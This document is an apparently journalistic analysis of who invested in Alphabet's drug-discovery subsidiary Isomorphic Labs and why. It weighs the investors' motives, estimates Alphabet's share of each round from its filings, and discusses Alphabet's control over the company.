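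Andreessen Horowitz's biology fund probably didn't supply most of the firm's investment. In January 2026 the firm announced $15 billion of new funds, including $700 million for biology and health and $6.75 billion for growth-stage companies. A $500 million investment in Isomorphic would take up 71% of the biology fund but about 7% of the growth fund. The size of the firm's investment is unknown, and a small one could have come from either fund. If the growth fund paid, people who mostly invest in large technology companies may have made the decision, perhaps with advice from the biology team.

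Andreessen Horowitz also has a connection to Eli Lilly, one of Isomorphic's partners. In January 2025 the two companies launched a fund of up to $500 million, which Lilly finances and Andreessen Horowitz's bio and health team manages. Lilly had signed its drug design partnership with Isomorphic a year earlier. If the fund bought shares in the Series C, Lilly would now indirectly own a small part of a company it pays to design drugs.

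No public evidence shows that the fund took part in the round, and it was probably too small to play a large role. Even if it had raised the maximum and invested all of it, it would have bought a tenth of the round, or about 1% of Isomorphic at a post-money valuation of $50 billion. A fund of that size would normally spread its money over many younger companies.

The joint fund with Lilly is weak evidence that Andreessen Horowitz had any special insight into Isomorphic. Lilly knows how well Isomorphic's designs perform in at least some projects, which would be very useful to an investor, but its contract with Isomorphic probably restricts what it can share. Andreessen Horowitz would also have had access to Isomorphic's own data as a prospective investor.

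### The unnamed investors

Companies usually name the investors whose reputations help them, so the "several other new investors" in Isomorphic's release may be smaller or less well known. Some investors also prefer not to be named in announcements, and a special-purpose vehicle can represent many clients under a name the public wouldn't recognize.

Stripes, a New York growth investor unrelated to the payments company Stripe, has also shown interest in Isomorphic. *Reimagining Drug Discovery with AI*, a web page Stripes made specifically for Isomorphic, presents the firm's earlier investments and states, "We believe Isomorphic Labs will revolutionize drug discovery." The page is undated, but it lists a December 2024 investment in Databricks among recent deals, so Stripes could have made it with any of Isomorphic's three rounds in mind. It reads like a pitch to be allowed to invest, but it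 doesn't show that Isomorphic accepted.

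## The returning outside investors: Thrive Capital and three state-backed funds

Thrive Capital, MGX, Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund already owned shares in Isomorphic when the Series C opened, and all four bought more. They had probably watched the company more closely than the new investors had, though three of them had been shareholders for only six months.

### Thrive Capital's stated reasons

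Thrive is a New York venture firm founded and run by Joshua Kushner. In March 2025 it became the first outside investor to lead a round in Isomorphic Labs. In Isomorphic's release, Kushner said that Thrive looks for "category-defining companies" and invests in them "with singular conviction". He thought Isomorphic had earned a "rare position to define a new age of drug discovery and design".

Fourteen months later Thrive led the Series B. In Isomorphic Labs' May 2026 release, Kushner said Thrive's conviction in the team had "only deepened" over the past year because the team had made significant progress in building a unified drug design engine. The rest of his statement closely followed his first one, including the phrase "new age of drug discovery and design". The main addition is the claim of progress, which is hard to check because Kushner gave no measurement and the company had already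 described its engine as unified in 2025.

Neither statement mentions a drug candidate or a price. Kushner may well have had more specific reasons, since investors rarely put their analysis in a press release. His reasons for investing a third time aren't public, because Isomorphic Labs' November release quotes only the two co-leads. Thrive also backs OpenAI, as Bloomberg's *Alphabet's AI Drug Unit Raises $600 Million From OpenAI Backer* (2025) noted, and Pratty counts OpenAI among Isomorphic's competitors.

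### Why the lead may have changed

Thrive's move from lead investor to participant looks like a loss of enthusiasm, but there are several more ordinary explanations.

Isomorphic may have wanted an outside check on the price. No new investor had negotiated the company's value since March 2025. When a new investor sets the price, directors can more easily defend it to employees, smaller shareholders and the next group of investors.

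Thrive may also have been close to its fund's limit for a single company. Suppose a $10 billion fund can invest at most 15% in any one company and has already put $900 million into Isomorphic. It could invest another $600 million, which is 12% of the Series C but perhaps too little to lead it. Funds usually measure these limits by what they paid, so a rise in the value of their existing shares would not count toward the limit.

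The third possibility, that $5 billion was too large a round for Thrive to lead, is less convincing, because in 2024 Thrive led a $6.6 billion round for OpenAI and a $10 billion round for the data company Databricks. A lead investor need not supply most of the money, and Thrive did not in either round, so size would matter mainly in combination with an exposure limit.

Finally, Thrive may have thought the price was too high, or offered less than Greenoaks and Sequoia did. Each explanation would leave different traces in the company's records:

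| Explanation | Thrive's likely purchase in the Series C | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check on the price | Its pro-rata share or more | Board papers that asked for a new lead before talks on price began |
| Exposure limit | Less than its pro-rata share, perhaps with more through a special-purpose vehicle | The limit in Thrive's fund agreement and the total it had already invested |
| Size of the round | At least as many dollars as in the Series B | An offer from Thrive to lead a smaller round |
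| Doubts about the price | A token amount | A lower offer from Thrive, or a sale of its older shares |

The amount Thrive invested would be the most useful figure. If Thrive owned 4% of Isomorphic before the round, its pro-rata share of the round was $200 million. An investment of that size would make serious doubts about the price unlikely. An investment of $50 million would fit either doubts or an exposure limit, and an outsider would need the fund agreement to tell which. If the round sold 10% of the company, that smaller investment would have reduced Thrive's stake only to 3.7%. The explanations can also overlap, because a fund near its limit has good reason to welcome a new lead investor when the company wants one to set a fresh price.

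### MGX of Abu Dhabi

Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) described the three state-backed investors that joined in May as sovereign wealth funds. The term usually means a fund that invests a country's savings, such as oil income or budget surpluses. It fits Temasek fairly well, MGX loosely and the British fund hardly at all. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion*, took the list of investors as a sign that the company's backing had broadened geographically. That is true, but the three funds differ greatly in size and in what their governments want from them.

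MGX is a specialist AI investor that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, with the state investment company Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. Maceda, writing for the business news site Zawya, calls it state-backed. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, so MGX is unlikely to invest in AI only to make money.

Most of MGX's money goes into AI models and the computers that run them. It was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, and partnered with BlackRock and Microsoft to buy and build data centres. It also owns shares in Anthropic and xAI. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Doubles Down on AI*, MGX co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI and projected more than 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure capacity for 2026, about the output of eight large nuclear reactors. Isomorphic's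 whole Series B was less than 2% the size of that OpenAI round, so even a large share of Isomorphic's funding could be a minor investment for MGX.

The MGX board presented the investment as an expansion into fast-growing uses of AI such as drug discovery. MENA Startup Digest's *MGX Joins $2.1B Round for Isomorphic Labs* went further, describing a strategic shift among Gulf investors from chips and data centres to specialised applications. "Shift" is probably too strong, because MGX listed life sciences among its areas of interest when it launched and was still putting far more money into models and infrastructure in 2026.

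MGX may want more than a financial return. Abu Dhabi is trying to build an economy that can outlast its oil, and it already has a large health company, M42, which G42 and Mubadala created from their healthcare businesses. M42 runs hospitals and a national genome-sequencing programme, so it could help Isomorphic study the mechanisms of disease. The investment also gives Abu Dhabi another link to Alphabet. These motives are inferences from MGX's other interests. Neither of Isomorphic's 2026 funding releases quotes MGX, and Isomorphic has announced no research project or office in the Emirates.

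Computing power is a less likely motive for Isomorphic, although MGX has plenty of it. According to Dina, Hassabis told Bloomberg in November that Isomorphic has "very secure compute pipelines".

### Temasek of Singapore

The Singaporean state owns all of Temasek through its finance minister, who holds the shares as a legal body. The government founded the company in 1974 to hold its stakes in local businesses, and Temasek now invests around the world. It aims to earn good long-term returns and says the government doesn't direct its investment decisions. It valued its portfolio at S$434 billion (roughly US$320 billion) in March 2025, so even a US$1 billion investment in Isomorphic would be about 0.3% of the total.

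Temasek has more experience with medicine than MGX or the American firms that led the Series C. In 2020 it led a $250 million investment in BioNTech, the German company that developed a Covid-19 vaccine with Pfizer. It also set up ClavystBio, which invests in young life-science companies and helps start new ones in Singapore. Temasek therefore has access to people who can interpret early drug data, which makes its decision to invest again in November slightly more informative than the same decision by a pure technology investor.

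Temasek has also been a minority shareholder in other Alphabet companies. It invested $800 million in Verily, Alphabet's health technology business, in 2017, and bought shares in Waymo, its self-driving car company, in 2021 and 2026. Waymo now runs a large commercial taxi service, while Verily has changed direction repeatedly and closed its medical devices programme in 2025. Temasek would have learned from both how Alphabet treats minority shareholders, and it still invested in a third Alphabet company.

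Isomorphic's 2026 releases contain no statement from Temasek. Singapore has spent more than two decades attracting drug research and manufacturing, so the government would probably welcome an Isomorphic laboratory or trial there. But Isomorphic has announced no such plans, and there is no public sign that Temasek asked for any. Of the three state-backed funds, Temasek seems to have invested for reasons most like an ordinary investor's.

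### The UK Sovereign AI Fund

The British fund is by far the smallest of the three and has disclosed the most. It started with £500 million, and the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026) reports that the latest Budget added £140 million. It invests through British Technology Investments, a government-owned company. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) that an independent committee would take the vast majority of investment decisions, while exceptional cases could go to the company's board. In another answer published by Parallel Parliament, he said that ministers set the fund's mission, budget and risk appetite. The government has not disclosed whether Isomorphic counted as an exceptional case.

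The fund exists to help AI companies start and grow in Britain. On 12 May 2026, less than a month after its launch, it announced its investment in Isomorphic, only the third company in which it had bought shares. In the UK government's announcement, *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*, Joséphine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, called Isomorphic one of the most consequential companies in the world and stressed that its founders were building it in Britain. Liz Kendall, then science and technology secretary, said its work could cut years off drug development.

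The same announcement omitted the size of the investment as commercially sensitive. It gave a typical range of £1 million to £10 million, but noted that every company's circumstances differ. An investment of £10 million would have been about $13 million, or 0.6% of the Series B. In November the fund joined a $70 million round for Agon, a British defence start-up, where the same amount would have been almost a fifth of the total. The fund could have invested more than usual in Isomorphic, but even £50 million, a tenth of its original budget, would have covered only about 3% of the Series B.

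A stake that small can still make money for taxpayers. If the fund invested £10 million (about $13 million) and the shares rose tenfold in value, its stake would be worth £100 million, a fifth of the £500 million the fund started with. But the stake can't give the fund much influence, because at a post-money valuation of $50 billion, $13 million buys less than 0.03% of the company.

The government justifies the investment as a way to keep research, jobs and profits in the country. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) argues that British companies have too often had to raise money abroad, and names DeepMind and the chip designer Arm as standout successes. But both were sold to foreign companies, DeepMind to Google in 2014 and Arm to Japan's SoftBank in 2016. British money couldn't prevent foreign ownership of Isomorphic, because Alphabet has owned it from the beginning. The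 realistic aim is to keep its scientists and laboratories in London.

Sovereign AI also offered Isomorphic help that private investors can't provide, including visas and access to public supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). The computer access is probably less valuable to Isomorphic than the visas. The fund offers each company up to a million hours of processor time, or about 114 chips running for a year, according to Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*. That could transform a company of ten people, but it would add little to what Isomorphic can afford. The fund's standard package also includes ten fast-tracked visas for research staff, each granted within one working day, which would help Isomorphic because it recruits scientists from all over the world.

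Britain's health service may matter more than either as Isomorphic approaches its first trials. The fund advertises the country's large health datasets and linked clinical trial networks as advantages that other countries can't easily copy. Owning a few shares gives Isomorphic's managers another contact in government when they choose where to run a trial, though it doesn't give the government a new way to offer the data or networks.

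### Public money in an Alphabet company

Critics have questioned whether a fund with this mission should back a company like Isomorphic. The headline of The Stack's *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund* contrasts the fund's focus on start-ups with its investment in a Google-owned laboratory's $2.1 billion round. The fund's own strategy strengthens the objection, because it aims to invest early, when its backing can have an outsized effect on a company. According to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed "Craig David would blush at"* (2026), the fund's chair, James Wise, defended its small cheques at the launch by saying that they could change a company's course and that the fund would later introduce founders to leading investors. Isomorphic already had leading investors, and a £10 million cheque would hardly have changed its course.

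The other complaint is about ownership. For *Who owns the future?*, Darling used freedom of information requests to find that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were US-owned. The government had attached no conditions to the investments, so in Darling's view it couldn't stop those companies from relocating or being sold to a large technology firm. The article doesn't name Isomorphic, but Isomorphic also has an American owner.

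Darling's argument is right about relocation but too strong about takeovers. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block the purchase of companies in sensitive fields, including AI, whether or not the state owns shares in them. The Act wouldn't prevent Isomorphic from hiring its next thousand scientists in Massachusetts instead of London. A condition in the investment agreement could in principle discourage relocation, for example by requiring the company to buy back the fund's shares at a high price if it moved its headquarters.

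No such condition for Isomorphic is public, and the fund had little bargaining power to demand one. It promises to invest on market terms, and a company raising $2.1 billion can easily turn down an investor that wants special terms for a few million pounds. The fund could more realistically set stronger conditions in smaller rounds, or in return for things that only the state can supply. It already does something like this with computing time. Some start-ups that received it had to give the fund first refusal on a future investment.

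The government answered the general criticism in the House of Lords on 1 June. Hansard's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) records a peer asking how the government would keep successful companies from leaving once they needed larger sums. The minister pointed to measures to make Britain attractive: public computing power, government contracts and special zones for AI infrastructure. The minister defined sovereignty as having the "capability, access and influence" to make technology serve British interests, which doesn't require British ownership.

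By that definition, Isomorphic brings Britain a good deal of capability, because it trains and employs researchers in London. It guarantees Britain much less access, since it keeps its engine private and can sell its medicines anywhere. The fund's tiny shareholding adds very little influence. The investment is easier to defend on financial grounds. The law firm Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* points out that the fund buys shares on commercial terms rather than giving grants, so taxpayers should benefit if the companies succeed. If the reports of a sharp rise in Isomorphic's valuation since May are correct, the fund already has a paper profit.

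### What a second investment within six months shows

Existing shareholders often receive regular accounts and progress reports, and some can attend board meetings. They may know things the public doesn't, such as when the first human trial is planned. Hassabis declined to give Bloomberg an updated target for that trial in November. MGX, Temasek and the British fund had also studied the company before they invested in May. By November they could compare what Isomorphic had told them with what it had done since.

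Six months is far too short, however, to find out whether a drug works in patients. In that time, a company can improve a model, make and test new molecules, or miss a deadline. The funds' decision to buy again therefore mostly indicates that nothing had gone badly wrong since May.

They also had a financial reason to support the round, since a higher valuation would raise the paper value of the shares they already held. Suppose a fund paid $200 million for 1% of Isomorphic in May, at an invented valuation of $20 billion, and the Series C then valued the company at $45 billion before the new money. The fund's shares would now be worth $450 million, a paper gain of $250 million. A venture firm can report that gain to its clients and use it to raise its next fund, and a state-backed fund can show it to its government. Buying its pro-rata share of the Series C would cost the fund $50 million,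 a fifth of the gain.

The fund would get the same gain on its old shares if it bought nothing, as long as the round still went ahead. But new investors often ask whether existing ones are taking part, and may worry if they aren't. So an existing shareholder can have good reason to buy a small number of shares even if it has doubts. Some investment agreements also take rights away from shareholders who don't invest in a later round, though nobody has reported such a term at Isomorphic.

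Existing investors often buy again, so their participation is weaker evidence of a company's strength than their absence would have been of its weakness. Suppose, for example, that they return in 90% of the rounds held by strong companies and 70% of those held by mediocre ones. If a company initially seemed equally likely to be strong or mediocre, an investor's return would raise the chance that it is strong to only 56%, while a refusal would lower it to 25%. The four returning investors also relied largely on information from the same company, so their decisions shouldn't be counted as four separate pieces of evidence.

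The evidence would be much better if we knew how much each existing investor put in. "Participation from all existing investors" could describe a fund that bought a token number of shares or one that tried to double its stake. An existing shareholder that asks for more than its pro-rata share, at a price newcomers negotiated, is risking extra money on what it has learned. Even the final stakes might not show which investors asked for more, because Isomorphic turned money away and may have cut back the larger requests.

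## Why Alphabet invests directly and through GV and CapitalG

Three of the ten investors that Isomorphic named in November (Alphabet, GV and CapitalG) invest Alphabet's money. Judging by its accounts, Alphabet supplied at least a third of the first round and almost three quarters of the second. It has said publicly why it invests in Isomorphic but not why it wants other investors there too. A shortage of cash seems an unlikely reason.

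### One owner, three routes

| | Alphabet itself | GV | CapitalG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose money | Alphabet's | Alphabet's | Alphabet's |
| Who decides | Alphabet's executives and board | GV's partners | CapitalG's partners |
| Usual investments | Its own subsidiaries and very large stakes in other companies | Companies of any age, many of them young | Growth-stage companies, mostly in software |
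| First investment in Isomorphic | 2021 | March 2025 | May 2026 |

Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, has overseen the Other Bets since 2023. These businesses, which Alphabet reports separately from Google, include Isomorphic. Google started GV in 2009 as Google Ventures and CapitalG in 2013 as Google Capital. Both describe themselves as independent funds that invest for profit, whether or not a deal helps Google, but Alphabet is their only client.

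GV is a natural investor in a drug company because it has backed biotech start-ups for more than a decade. It says it invested in Isomorphic in 2025 and names Krishna Yeshwant, a physician and managing partner, as the responsible investor. In Isomorphic's May 2026 press release, Yeshwant said the company's approach could create medicines "that will be better understood earlier in the process". This thesis is more specific than those most of the other investors have offered. A company that understands its molecules better before trials can drop the bad ones before spending much money on them.

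CapitalG is a less obvious fit because it usually backs companies with fast-growing sales, such as the payments company Stripe, and Isomorphic had no product to sell. Neither of the 2026 funding releases quotes CapitalG, so its reasons for investing are unknown.

Alphabet's total contribution to a round is the sum of what it invests directly, through GV and through CapitalG. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists both funds among the Other Bets, so when GV buys shares in Isomorphic, one Other Bet is paying another. Any profit goes back to Alphabet, apart from any bonus the fund's partners earn. If Alphabet put $1.5 billion into a hypothetical $5 billion round directly, $200 million through GV and $300 million through CapitalG, 60% of the money would come from outside Alphabet. Counting the two funds as outsiders would incorrectly raise that figure to 70%.

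The funds' decisions to invest are still slight evidence of Isomorphic's prospects, beyond Alphabet's own investment, because GV's partners could have spent the money on another company and their pay reportedly depends on how well their investments do. But it would be awkward for either fund to turn down a company owned by its only client, Alphabet.

### How much of each round came from Alphabet

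Isomorphic has never published how much each investor contributed. The only hints are the phrase "continued significant investment" in its November release and a report, relayed by 董, that Alphabet supplied "a large part" of the May round.

Some coverage has counted all the money raised as outside capital. After the Series B, Buntz put the "total outside capital raised to date" at about $2.6 billion, which is close to the $2.7 billion raised in the first two rounds, including whatever Alphabet paid. Bloomberg called the Series B Isomorphic's "second round of outside capital", which is easier to defend because outsiders did take part. MoveTheNeedle.news gives $7.7 billion as the amount raised across all three rounds, but it is similarly unclear how much of that came from outside Alphabet.

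Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US regulator, allows a rough estimate for the first two rounds. Alphabet combines its accounts with those of the companies it controls and cancels out payments between them. If it treats Isomorphic this way, GV's payments to Isomorphic don't appear in the combined accounts, but money from Thrive Capital, which is outside the group, should appear as proceeds from the "sale of interest in consolidated entities".

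That line shows $400 million for the first quarter of 2025, and Isomorphic announced its first round on the last day of that quarter. A copy of the annual accounts on edgar.tools, a company data site, shows the same $400 million for all of 2025, so no Alphabet subsidiary took in any more outside money later that year. Thrive was the only outside investor Isomorphic named in the round. Thrive therefore probably invested $400 million or less, which leaves at least $200 million for Alphabet and GV. The line shows $558 million for the second quarter of 2026, when Isomorphic announced the Series B.

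| Round | Total raised | Most that outsiders are likely to have paid | Least that Alphabet and its funds are likely to have paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | $600 million | $400 million (67%) | $200 million (33%) |
| Series B | $2.1 billion | $558 million (27%) | $1.54 billion (73%) |
| Series C | $5 billion | Unknown | Unknown |

These estimates are inferences, because the line combines all subsidiaries. It was $1.15 billion in 2024, before Isomorphic had taken any outside money, so other subsidiaries clearly contribute to it. If another subsidiary sold shares in the same quarter as Isomorphic, outsiders paid Isomorphic less than the table shows. They could have paid more if some of the Series B money arrived after 30 June, for example in instalments.

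The line seems to work as expected in a case where it can be checked. It shows $3.2 billion for the first quarter of 2026, when Waymo raised $16 billion. Alphabet had reportedly planned to supply about $13 billion of that, which would leave about $3 billion from other investors. The Series B estimate is also consistent with the report that Alphabet supplied a large part of the round.

If the estimate is right, the four outside investors in the Series B paid less than $140 million each on average. In the May release, Hassabis called the round "a massive vote of confidence from a diverse group of top-tier international investors". The group was diverse, but nearly three quarters of the money would have come from Alphabet, the company's existing owner. The round would also have diluted Alphabet very little. If the Series B sold 15% of Isomorphic and Alphabet bought 73% of the new shares, its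 stake fell by at most about four percentage points (27% of 15%).

By the same estimate, outsiders had put no more than about $960 million into Isomorphic before November. Even if Alphabet had stayed out of the Series C, the outside total would be just under $6 billion of the $7.7 billion. If Alphabet and its funds bought half of the round, that total would be about $3.5 billion. Alphabet's annual report for 2026, due early next year, should narrow this range because the line will include whatever outsiders paid in November and December.

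### The reasons Alphabet has given

Porat gave the fullest statement in the May release. She said Isomorphic had made "extraordinary progress" in using AI to speed up drug discovery, and that Alphabet was excited by "the early promise of the technology platform". She said the money would help "bring important interventions to market with greater speed", but named no drug, date or expected return. Her reference to early promise was more careful than Hassabis's statement in the same release that the company had shown its approach to be "fundamentally sound".

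Two months later, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, placed Isomorphic within a wider strategy of backing companies and in-house projects that put new AI research to practical use (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Isomorphic fits that description unusually well, since it began as an attempt to turn AlphaFold into medicines. Pichai gave it one sentence, after Waymo's new vehicle and deliveries by Wing, Alphabet's drone company. He said Isomorphic had "raised over $2 billion" but did not mention that some of that money came from Alphabet.

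Both statements would make as much sense if Alphabet still owned every share. Alphabet could have accelerated the work by paying for all of it, as it did until 2025.

### Whether Alphabet needed the money

Alphabet's finances came under strain in 2026. In the third quarter, it spent a record $51.4 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment, and its free cash flow (cash from running the business minus this capital spending) was minus $9.1 billion, according to Gerut (2026) in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Alphabet still made $26.2 billion in net income, but Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that capital spending was 121% of the cash the business generated.

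The fourth quarter was likely to be worse. Rijo estimated that Alphabet would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to meet its plan for the year, which implies a total of $195 billion to $205 billion. If the business generated about $42 billion in cash, as it did in the third quarter, spending would exceed that cash by $21 billion to $31 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, also put Alphabet's future spending commitments at $1.08 trillion, some of them extending past 2031.

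EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) reported a one-day fall on 29 October, as shareholders reacted to the spending. Estimates made during the day put the loss of market value at around $500 billion. The fall may have made Alphabet less keen to invest a large sum in November, but it can't be why Isomorphic sought investors, because Bloomberg had reported the funding talks three weeks earlier.

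The Series C is small relative to Alphabet's resources, which weakens this explanation. The whole $5 billion round is about 2.5% of Alphabet's capital budget for 2026, or nine days of spending. Alphabet had $242.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, including $80 billion of SpaceX stock that it could not yet freely sell. The round is about 3% of the remainder. In the first nine months of the year, Alphabet raised roughly $147 billion by selling shares and borrowing. It could have covered all of Isomorphic's round by raising 3% or 4% more.

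If Alphabet had been desperate for cash, it would have started by cutting its much larger investments in other private companies. It spent $22.1 billion on such stakes in the first half of 2026, more than four times the size of the Series C, and committed up to $20 billion more to one unnamed company if that company meets certain targets by 2030.

A shortage of cash can't explain why Alphabet let Isomorphic take its first outside money in March 2025. In the first half of that year, Alphabet generated $24.3 billion of free cash flow and spent $28.3 billion buying back its own shares. Thrive's investment of at most $400 million would have paid for under three days of buybacks. A need for cash could explain why the rounds grew, or why outsiders paid for more of the latest one, if they did. By 2026 Alphabet had stopped its buybacks and was selling new shares, so money from Greenoaks reduced the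 amount it had to raise elsewhere.

Future costs give Alphabet a stronger reason to want partners than present costs do. At $2.5 billion per approved drug, 20 drugs a year would cost $50 billion, a quarter of Alphabet's capital budget, and Hassabis wants hundreds. Even if AI greatly reduced that figure, Alphabet would still have good reason to want partners who already know the company and can share the cost.

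### What outsiders offer besides cash

Staff pay may be the best reason for having outside shareholders. Isomorphic competes for AI researchers with start-ups that can offer shares that might multiply in value. Alphabet shares would barely reward researchers for Isomorphic's success, because Isomorphic is too small a part of Alphabet. Alphabet was worth about $3.5 trillion after its share price fell in October, and Isomorphic's reported valuation of $50 billion was about 1.4% of that. If Isomorphic doubled in value, a researcher with $1 million in Alphabet shares would gain at most about $14,000, compared with $1 million for the same amount in Isomorphic shares.

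A subsidiary can give its staff shares without any outside investors, but then the owner decides what the shares are worth. Employees are more likely to believe a price that Thrive or Sequoia has paid, and later rounds may give them a chance to sell. None of Isomorphic's funding releases mentions staff shares, so this is an inference. It fits the timing, since Isomorphic planned to use money from each of its first two rounds to hire.

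An outside price also became useful once Thrive invested. While Alphabet owned all of Isomorphic, the price it paid for new shares made no difference to anyone. With Thrive as a shareholder, a low price would have let Alphabet increase its stake at Thrive's expense, and a high one would have made Alphabet overpay. Hassabis would be badly placed to set the price because he works for both the buyer and the seller. According to 董, he became Alphabet's chief scientist in August 2026 while remaining chief executive of Isomorphic. Having Greenoaks and Sequoia set the price avoids that conflict. This helps explain why outsiders led the later rounds, but not why Alphabet accepted an outside investor in the first place.

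Sharing risk is a weaker reason, at least as insurance against loss. If Alphabet had funded the whole Series C and lost it all, the loss would have been less than a fifth of its third-quarter profit. Selling shares at a fair price also reduces expected gains as much as expected losses. Small investors accept that trade because one failure could ruin them, but a company of Alphabet's size has little need to.

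Outside investors can also reduce the risk that Alphabet keeps funding a project because it has grown attached to it. A parent company can fund a disappointing subsidiary for years without anyone forcing it to reconsider. If Isomorphic has to persuade new investors every year or two, Alphabet regularly learns whether anyone else would still fund it. This only works if those investors judge the company for themselves, because Alphabet learns little from investors who are mainly following its lead.

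By continuing to invest, Alphabet reassures new investors and slows the decline of its own stake. A smaller stake would give it less of Isomorphic's future profits and might eventually lead it to lose control. Alphabet could have afforded its full pro-rata share of the Series C, and Isomorphic had more offers than it needed, so if outsiders took up part of that share, Alphabet was probably content to let them.

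## How Alphabet's control changes as outsiders buy in

Alphabet very probably still owns most of Isomorphic's shares after the Series C, and there is no public sign that it has lost control. But its ownership and control can change at different speeds, because its power to choose directors depends on its votes rather than on the shares that give it a claim on future profits. Alphabet applies separate accounting rules to determine whether Isomorphic's results belong in its accounts. Isomorphic could also keep relying on DeepMind's research and Google's computers long after Alphabet sold all its shares.

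### Shares and votes

In May, Hassabis declined to disclose Alphabet's stake, but Alphabet very likely still owns a majority, given how much outsiders have paid. Judging by Alphabet's accounts, outsiders paid at most $400 million in the first round and $558 million in the Series B. Even if Alphabet bought none of the Series C and the round sold 12.5% of the company, the most that any reported valuation implies, outsiders would own more than half of Isomorphic today only if they had owned about 43% before the round.

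The Series B can't have raised outsiders' stake to 43%, because they bought only about 27% of the shares sold. They would have needed to own at least 43% already in March 2025. If $400 million bought that much, Isomorphic was worth about $930 million, including the $600 million it had just raised. The remaining $330 million is hard to believe as the value of everything else in a company that had signed two partnerships worth up to nearly $3 billion. This calculation ignores staff shares and relies on estimates of what outsiders paid, but neither is likely to change the conclusion. Alphabet also bought shares in the Series C.

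Alphabet's share of the votes at Isomorphic is harder to work out than its ownership, because Isomorphic has not published its voting terms. The two can differ widely, as they do at Alphabet itself. In July 2026 Alphabet had 835 million Class B shares, 6.8% of its total. Each has ten votes, while Class A shares have one and Class C shares have none, so the Class B holders, mainly the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have about 59% of the votes. In June Alphabet also raised $19 billion from preferred shares with almost no voting rights, and it could have arranged something similar at Isomorphic.

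In a British company, shareholders can remove a director with a simple majority but need 75% of the votes cast to change the articles of association. A shareholder whose votes fell from 80% to 74% could still choose the whole board, but could no longer count on changing the articles alone. Venture investors also usually negotiate vetoes, often over a sale of the company or new shares that rank ahead of theirs. Even with a large majority, Alphabet may have needed Thrive Capital's consent to the terms of the Series C.

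### What the UK company register shows

The London company is Isomorphic Labs Limited, number 13223825 on the UK register. Two data sites that draw on the register differ on who owns it. Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, as of late 2025, lists a single shareholder and gives Alphabet Inc. as the controller. CorpSignals' *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, from spring 2026, lists no owners, on the grounds that each shareholder has less than 25%.

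A British company has to register anyone who holds more than 25% of its shares or votes, or who can appoint most of its board. If CorpSignals' explanation were right, Alphabet would have gone from owning all of Isomorphic to owning less than a quarter in about a year. Thrive was the only outside investor Isomorphic had named, and its $400 million would have had to buy more than 75% of the company. That would value Isomorphic at less than $533 million, even though it had just raised $600 million in cash.

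The CorpSignals text also looks automatically generated. It classes Isomorphic as a large company for passing two of three tests (turnover, balance sheet and staff), but the page gives no number of employees. Endole lists 125 employees and no reported turnover. CorpSignals most likely had no record of a controller and used a standard sentence instead. Endole's listing of Alphabet as controller is much more credible.

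However, the single shareholder listed on Endole is weaker evidence than it looks, because the latest confirmation statement there is dated 23 February 2025, five weeks before the first outside round. That statement would show one shareholder even if Thrive had bought shares in the London company in March. The next statement, dated 23 February 2026, should show whether it did.

The outside investors may instead own shares in a company above the London one. The London company's own share issues offer some evidence. Endole's list of filings includes one on 3 September 2024, which matches Sifted's report that £182 million came from "parent company Alphabet" that month.

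The same list shows two share issues in 2025. The first was on 31 March, the day Isomorphic Labs announced its first outside round, and would fit either structure. The second was on 31 August, but Isomorphic announced no round that summer. Alphabet's accounts show no outside money coming into any of its subsidiaries after the first quarter of 2025, so the August money must have come from inside the group. Alphabet may have bought more shares, or the investors may have paid a parent company in March, which then passed the money to London as it was needed.

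The London company's board also suggests that Alphabet remains in control. Companies House's *Isomorphic Labs Limited* lists two directors, both in post since the company was formed in February 2021. Kenneth Yi, an attorney, is listed at Alphabet's headquarters in California, and Valentine Bohan, a business executive, at Google's Dublin office. Endole also lists Yi at DeepMind Holdings and Bohan at Fitbit, another Google company. Neither Hassabis nor anyone from Thrive is a director. A year after Thrive invested, CorpSignals still showed two directors, one resident in the United States and one in Ireland.

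A board without the chief executive or the lead investor looks like the board of a subsidiary that carries out a parent company's decisions. The outside investors therefore probably own shares in the parent, though the evidence is circumstantial.

If that parent is a US company, the UK register will be a poor guide to Alphabet's stake. A private US company doesn't normally count as a registrable controller, so the London company has to look through it to its majority holder, who is treated as holding all of the London shares. Alphabet could own 51% of the US parent and still appear in the register's top band, for holders of 75% or more. If its stake fell to 49%, it might disappear from the register. CorpSignals lists no owner, and it would be an important sign if the official register also listed none after the Series C.

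Isomorphic's accounts for 2025 may also show who controls the company. They were due at Companies House by 30 September 2026, and British accounting rules normally require a subsidiary to name its immediate parent and ultimate controller.

### How Alphabet accounts for Isomorphic

A parent company has to consolidate any company it controls. It adds all of that company's revenues, costs, assets and debts to its own, even if outsiders own a large minority of the shares.

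US accounting rules have two tests of control, and Alphabet uses both. Under the voting test, a parent normally consolidates a company when it has more than half the votes. The variable interest test covers companies where votes don't determine who has control, including some young companies that can't finance themselves without more support. A parent consolidates such a company if it directs the activities that most affect the results and stands to gain or lose a significant amount. A fall from 51% to 49% of the votes would therefore usually, but not always, end consolidation.

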